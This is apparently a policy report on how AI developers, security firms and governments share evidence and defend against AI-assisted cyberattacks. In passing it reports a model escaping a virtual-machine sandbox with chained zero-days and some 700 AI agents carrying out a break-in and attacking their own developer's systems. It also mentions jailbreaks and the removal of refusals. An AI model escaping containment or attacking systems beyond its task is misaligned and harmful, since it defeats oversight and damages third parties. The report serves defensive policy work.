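Patterns of use can connect accounts that have nothing else in common. An AI company with a copy of the attacker's penetration-testing instructions could have searched its traffic for the same text across all accounts. The attacker could avoid this by rewording the instructions. An honest tester might also use similar instructions, so a match is a reason to investigate but does not prove guilt.

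Such patterns can also help against other attackers. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), published three weeks after the firm's report on the banks, describes a different attacker who used ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model against several high-value targets. A detection rule for ARTEX written after the bank attacks might have helped some of these targets, depending on when they were attacked.

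How quickly the evidence has to travel depends on the attacker's pace. If an attacker breaks into r organisations a day, the first victim takes D days to notice, and a warning takes S more days to reach the others, then:

Victims before the warning = r × (D + S)

Suppose an attacker breaks into one bank a day and the first bank notices after two days. If its warning takes another five days to reach other banks, the attacker will have broken into seven by then. If the warning takes an hour, the attacker will have broken into about two. But an attacker who breaks into five banks a day will have broken into ten before even an instant warning, so sharing warnings quickly doesn't make up for slow detection.

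CrowdStrike published its findings a week after the first breach of a South Korean bank came to light. By then, five banks had reported leaks. The attacker may already have broken into some of the other four when the first breach was revealed, so an immediate warning might not have protected them all.

### What the law allows

In the United States, companies that share this kind of evidence rely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, says the act protects companies from liability when they monitor networks or share cyber threat information and defensive measures. It also gives them antitrust protection, keeps what they share confidential and limits how regulators can use it against them. Before sharing, a company must remove personal information it knows is not directly related to the threat.

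This law clearly covers the address of an attacking server. It is less clear whether it covers a customer's name, payment details and conversations with a model, because the AI company may have mistaken a security tester for a criminal. European data protection law treats such details as personal data, although it accepts network security as a legitimate reason to process them as far as necessary.

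Competition law affects how AI developers can cooperate because they are rivals. They can exchange evidence about an attack with fairly little legal risk, but agreeing to all refuse the same customer could look like a boycott. Each company is safer deciding for itself how to treat an account that another has reported. Separate decisions also give a tester whom one company has wrongly banned a chance of keeping access elsewhere.

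A temporary extension keeps the American protections in force until 11 December 2026, and banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend them through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Long-term renewal has stalled because Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, insists that it include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*). If the protections lapse, companies can still share threat information under contracts, but their lawyers will have to work out what protection each scheme offers.

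### The exchange among AI developers

Six large developers already exchange reports through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Forum's *Progress Update*, their voluntary agreement of March 2025 covers weaknesses in models, attempts to break into or manipulate them, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. Members have shared collections of jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards, and have used the exchange to develop guidance on requests that could serve either attackers or defenders.

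This exchange can help against attackers who use their own accounts. When a jailbreak works on one company's model, the others can test their own models for the same weakness and fix it. The Forum says the exchange has supported its members' work on safety and security, but it gives no figures for reports exchanged, accounts closed or attacks prevented.

The exchange would probably have done little to help the South Korean banks. It defines a threat as an attempt to attack an AI model, which does not clearly include a customer using a model to attack a bank. The developers of DeepSeek, GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 are also not members. In February 2026, the Forum planned to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other developers of the most advanced models.

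In June the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, asked a congressional subcommittee for clearer rules on what antitrust and export control law lets companies share, and on when information they volunteer to an agency might become public (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). Uncertainty about export controls could particularly hinder sharing with Chinese developers.

Meserole also advised against creating new institutions. Many sectors already have an information sharing and analysis centre, a membership body through which organisations such as banks or utilities exchange warnings, and Meserole thinks these centres should share information about AI models too. The advice serves the interests of an organisation that runs such a channel, but it makes practical sense. An exchange confined to AI developers cannot pass an attacker's internet address from a bank to the company hosting the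 model, so linking it to the sector centres matters more than creating another exchange.

Meserole wants these channels to favour useful information over volume. A hospital that cannot check all its own alerts will not benefit from thousands of unverified suspicions from AI companies.

### Testing security products before a model's release

An AI developer could let security firms test their products against a new model before its release. Each firm would have the model attack a simulated network protected by its product, record which actions raised an alert, and write detection rules for the actions that did not. Customers would receive the new rules before attackers could use the model.

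A delay of a few weeks is more useful for distributing detection rules than for patching, because the rules can reach customers within days, as CrowdSec's did for Java4Shell.

Existing tests suggest that security firms would find plenty to correct. In *BypassGym*, AI agents got past endpoint security products in most runs. The security research firm Trail of Bits asked GPT-5.6-Cyber to escape from a virtual machine, a simulated computer that developers use to contain AI agents. According to the firm's *From the maintainers*, the model escaped three times. In the last escape, it found three zero-days (previously unknown flaws) without help and combined them into a working exploit.

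Neither test is an ongoing arrangement for security firms to try every new model before its release. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had Mythos Preview from the start of Project Glasswing and could have used it this way, but Glasswing's published results are mostly counts of flaws. To judge how well security products detect a model's attacks, a hospital would need to know what share of them each product caught and how that share changed after the security firm updated the product.

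Such tests would give more people access to an unreleased model, and an attacker who obtained the results would learn exactly what each product misses. Rules based on how one model behaves may also fail against another, and the South Korean attacker used at least three. A security firm would therefore have to test against several models, including open-weight ones.

### Joint flaw-finding in Patch the Planet

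The most developed partnership between an AI developer and a security firm is Patch the Planet, which OpenAI and Trail of Bits launched on 22 June 2026. It aims to find flaws in open-source software without leaving volunteers to check and repair them.

OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a collaboration with the security firm Trail of Bits to fix flaws in software projects. Trail of Bits first asks a project's maintainers what kind of help they want. Its engineers then search the code with OpenAI's models, reproduce each flaw, remove duplicates and reassess the severity. They write patches and tests in the form the maintainers prefer, and the maintainers decide what to accept and when to disclose it. Two other firms, HackerOne and Calif, help with triage and disclosure. The first projects to take part included curl, Python and Go.

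The engineers also build testing tools that the projects can keep. In less than a day, they used GPT-5.5-Cyber to set up a fuzzing laboratory, a system that feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks. Trail of Bits estimates that the setup would normally take at least several weeks. Another tool uses the patterns of old CVEs to search for similar mistakes elsewhere.

Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the teams submitted 64 proposed code changes and filed 51 issues across 19 projects in the first week. The programme's undated running totals have since reached 72 codebases and 2,055 reported issues. The table compares these totals with those of the two other efforts that have published similar figures.

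| Programme | Reported | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's open-source scan, 2 November | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |
| Patch the Planet, undated | 2,055 | 472 | 23% |
| GitHub and Microsoft's six-project trial, 15 November | 99 | 55 | 56% |

The three efforts chose different projects, and maintainers have had different lengths of time to respond. Patch the Planet counts a fix once a project has accepted it into its code, which may be some time before users can install it. The figures still suggest that maintainers fix more of the flaws reported to them when someone has already checked the flaws and written the patches.

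Most issues in the Patch the Planet backlog still need someone to write a patch. Trail of Bits had written 679 patches, and projects had accepted 472 of them, or about 70%. The other 1,376 issues had no patch, even though the programme had strong models and paid engineers. For curl, deciding whether a flaw is real takes longer than fixing it, but across these 72 codebases, writing good fixes also seems to be a serious limit.

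Maintainers' comments on the programme are very favourable, though Trail of Bits chose which ones to publish. One maintainer's project had already undergone a security audit and received many reports from people using AI, yet the team found nine new vulnerabilities in four days. Another maintainer said the patches needed only minor changes. A third wrote that the project now had "hundreds of actionable bug reports", which is praise but also means a lot of work remains.

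Projects that join now get one engineer for a week. At that rate, covering the more than 1,000 projects in Anthropic's scan would take about 20 engineers working for a year. Large technology companies could easily afford that, but if the results so far are a guide, most of the issues would still be unpatched when the engineers moved on.

OpenAI's researchers found five exploitable flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, and Chrome's developers fixed three of them within days of the mistakes entering the code. This supports Mozilla's view that defenders can catch flaws while code is new. OpenAI also found a Firefox flaw with GPT-5.5 during safety tests, and Mozilla patched it two days before the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin. Five of the six teams registered to attack Firefox then withdrew, which OpenAI attributes to the patch. If OpenAI is right, several teams had probably been relying on the same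 flaw.

### Help during an attack

An organisation under attack may need a strong AI model immediately, but a commercial model's safeguards may block defensive work, as Hugging Face found in July. AI developers could avoid this by vetting defenders in advance. A hospital cannot wait for approval during an attack, but the incident response firm it calls could already be approved and serve many hospitals.

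AI companies also need a direct way to exchange evidence with victims. Three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI stopped the tests responsible for it, and a day later it found the connection between the two. About 700 OpenAI agents had taken part, according to TechInformed's account of an independent assessment by METR and Redwood Research.

If Hugging Face had sent AI companies coded fingerprints of the stolen credentials on the day of its announcement, OpenAI could have searched its own storage for matches and perhaps stopped the agents up to three days sooner. The intrusion was already over, so this would not have prevented the theft, but it could have limited what the agents did next, including their separate attack on OpenAI's own systems.

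### The open letter of August 2026

On 27 August, a day after publishing its technical report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI released *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. The other signatories included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Hugging Face and several major banks. TechInformed reported that more than 150 organisations signed.

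| Group | What the letter asks it to do |
|---|---|
| Every organisation | Treat cyber defence as urgently as a live incident, fix the most dangerous weaknesses first, and use cheaper models for broad checks and the strongest ones for the hardest problems |
| Security and technology firms | Help infrastructure operators install tools and check fixes, work with equipment makers on patches and interim advice, and share threat intelligence |
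| Governments | Pay for defence where essential services lack staff or money, expand trusted access faster, strengthen existing sharing channels and impose costs on attackers |
| AI developers | Provide model access, money, training and hands-on support, make AI agents' identities traceable, and share tools and threat assessments |

Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* also lists access to developers' most capable response models during major incidents, which is more specific than the "responsible model access" in the letter on OpenAI's website. Axios notes that the signatories offered no commitments, deadlines or specific investments. TechInformed adds that the letter does not specify which signatories will provide the money and support it calls for, and that some used it to promote existing products. The password manager 1Password, for example, pointed to its integrations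 with AI tools.

The letter asks security firms to measure progress by how many organisations they have protected, how quickly they contain attacks and whether fixes work. If signatories published those figures, outsiders could tell whether the letter had changed anything.

### What signatories have done since

OpenAI made the largest commitment a week later. Its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promises $1 billion in subsidised model access, training, technical support and partnerships for essential services around the world. The American part, Daybreak for America, is for local governments, water systems, electricity providers, regional banks and other infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports that it includes a pilot to train state and local governments' defenders through the Multi-State Information Sharing and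 Analysis Center. OpenAI is also working with more than 35 technology and security services to build its models into their products.

The United States alone has roughly 50,000 community water systems and 6,000 hospitals. Splitting $1 billion equally among them would give each about $18,000, much less than a year's pay for one security specialist. Most of the help is also in kind rather than cash, and model credits are of little use to a utility that has no staff to use them. Axios notes that many operators need more workers who understand how to protect physical systems. Utilities may therefore benefit more from models built into products they already have than from direct access to models.

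Other signatories have acted too. Google's subsidiary Wiz launched Scan for Good in September, and Microsoft and GitHub published the results of their repair trial in November. They may have planned this work before signing the letter, so it is hard to say how much of it resulted from the letter.

Partnerships with firms that know a particular sector could address the lack of specialist knowledge. Johnson reported in November that OpenAI had announced a partnership with Dragos, a security firm for operational technology. The report gave no terms or results. An AI model may detect a flaw in a controller but fail to predict whether a restart would stop a pump. Dragos's engineers could judge which findings are dangerous in a working plant and which compensating controls are safe. They could also help OpenAI distinguish a plant engineer's requests from an attacker's.

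Such knowledge is already needed. When the letter came out, Axios reported that a recent attack on US water systems had used a script that appeared to be AI-generated.

### Executive Order 14409

The US government's main response is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It gives CISA 30 days to issue directives that speed up the defence of civilian federal systems. The June patching directive was one result. CISA must also expand services that use AI for defence, and it must help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the most capable AI models where appropriate.

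Under a separate part of the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which new models have enough cyber ability to count as "covered frontier models". Developers of these models may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them, and may work with the government to choose those partners. The government could use this process to get new models to the security firms that protect hospitals and utilities, but the order does not require anyone to test security products.

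The process is entirely voluntary, and the order does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department suspended Anthropic's models under export controls. The report suggests that Congress consider how the suspension might affect companies' willingness to comply. A developer may be slower to volunteer evidence of a model's abilities if it fears that the government will use the evidence to restrict sales.

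The order also directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. This may deter criminals in countries that cooperate with the US, but will have less effect on state-sponsored groups.

### Gold Eagle

The order's most direct attempt at cooperation is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for AI-discovered flaws. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War manage it, and it launched in mid-July, about two weeks after the deadline. It is supposed to check reported flaws, remove duplicates, help distribute patches and stop different groups from scanning the same software. Reports arrive through CERT/CC's existing platform.

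Suppose three programmes each report 100 flaws in one open-source project, of which 60 are found by all three and 40 are found by that programme alone. The maintainers receive 300 reports about 180 different flaws. At half an hour each, the 120 duplicates take 60 hours to handle. A clearinghouse that removes duplicates could save the maintainers those 60 hours, but only if all three programmes use it.

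Experts who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive a month after the launch disagreed about its value. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, said that removing duplicates and sending fixes to everyone affected would have "real value", but she expected researchers outside the scheme to keep scanning whatever they liked. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding security firm Corridor, saw no need for the government to step in and wanted it to restore CISA's staff and partnerships instead. Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the software security firm Chainguard, thought the government could help most by telling people about a flaw and how to respond to it. Chainguard runs its own coordination project, Athena, and the Linux Foundation, IBM and Red Hat have launched others.

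Staffing and funding are also problems. Moussouris said CERT/CC does not have enough analysts for a programme of this size, so reports could wait for weeks or months. The Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. A collection of unpatched flaws would also be a valuable target for spies and criminals. This may make companies reluctant to contribute, and GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* says the scheme's success depends on companies trusting it enough to share what they find.

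Gold Eagle handles software flaws rather than attackers. According to Wiley Rein's alert, organisations should keep reporting active incidents through existing channels. A South Korean bank's evidence about the ARTEX user would therefore not belong in Gold Eagle, even if the same evidence came from an American bank.

### Incident alerts under the Paris Call

Signatories of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a November 2026 declaration, promise to share alerts about serious incidents. Six countries and ten companies signed it, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to The Next Web. The US, China, Google and Meta did not, and the declaration sets no deadlines. For the alerts to help a bank, the signatories would have to agree what counts as serious, who receives an alert and how many hours the sender has to send it. Governments could use the alerts to share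 evidence across borders, as the South Korean attacks required, but China, where several of the models came from, would not be included.

### Which measures work against each route

Access through resellers is the hardest for a model's developer to police, because banning a reseller also cuts off its honest customers. A developer could require resellers to verify their customers' identities and attach a unique code to each customer's requests. The developer could then block an attacker without cutting off the reseller's other customers. American developers don't control who resells DeepSeek's models, so DeepSeek would have to impose such a rule itself.

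The table compares the three main routes by which an attacker can get a model. The last three measures work against all three routes because they do not depend on seeing the attacker's requests.

| Measure | Attacker's own account | Reseller | Open-weight model run privately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and classifiers | Can block hostile requests, unless the attacker finds a jailbreak | Can block them if the developer's safeguards still apply | Attackers can remove refusals and leave out classifiers |
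| Identity and payment checks | Make it harder to return after a ban | Help only if the reseller checks its customers | No effect, unless the attacker has to rent a machine from a company that checks |
| Misuse reports between AI companies | Help other companies find the same person | Can expose a reseller that many attackers use | AI companies have no requests to report |
| Attack evidence shared between banks, security firms and AI companies | Helps other targets block the attacker, and the AI company find the account | Helps other targets, and can lead through the reseller to the customer | Helps other targets, but there is no account to close |
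| Security products tested against strong models | Can detect the intrusion | Can detect the intrusion | Can detect the intrusion |
| Joint flaw-finding and repair | Removes flaws the attacker could use, once users install the patches | Same effect | Same effect |
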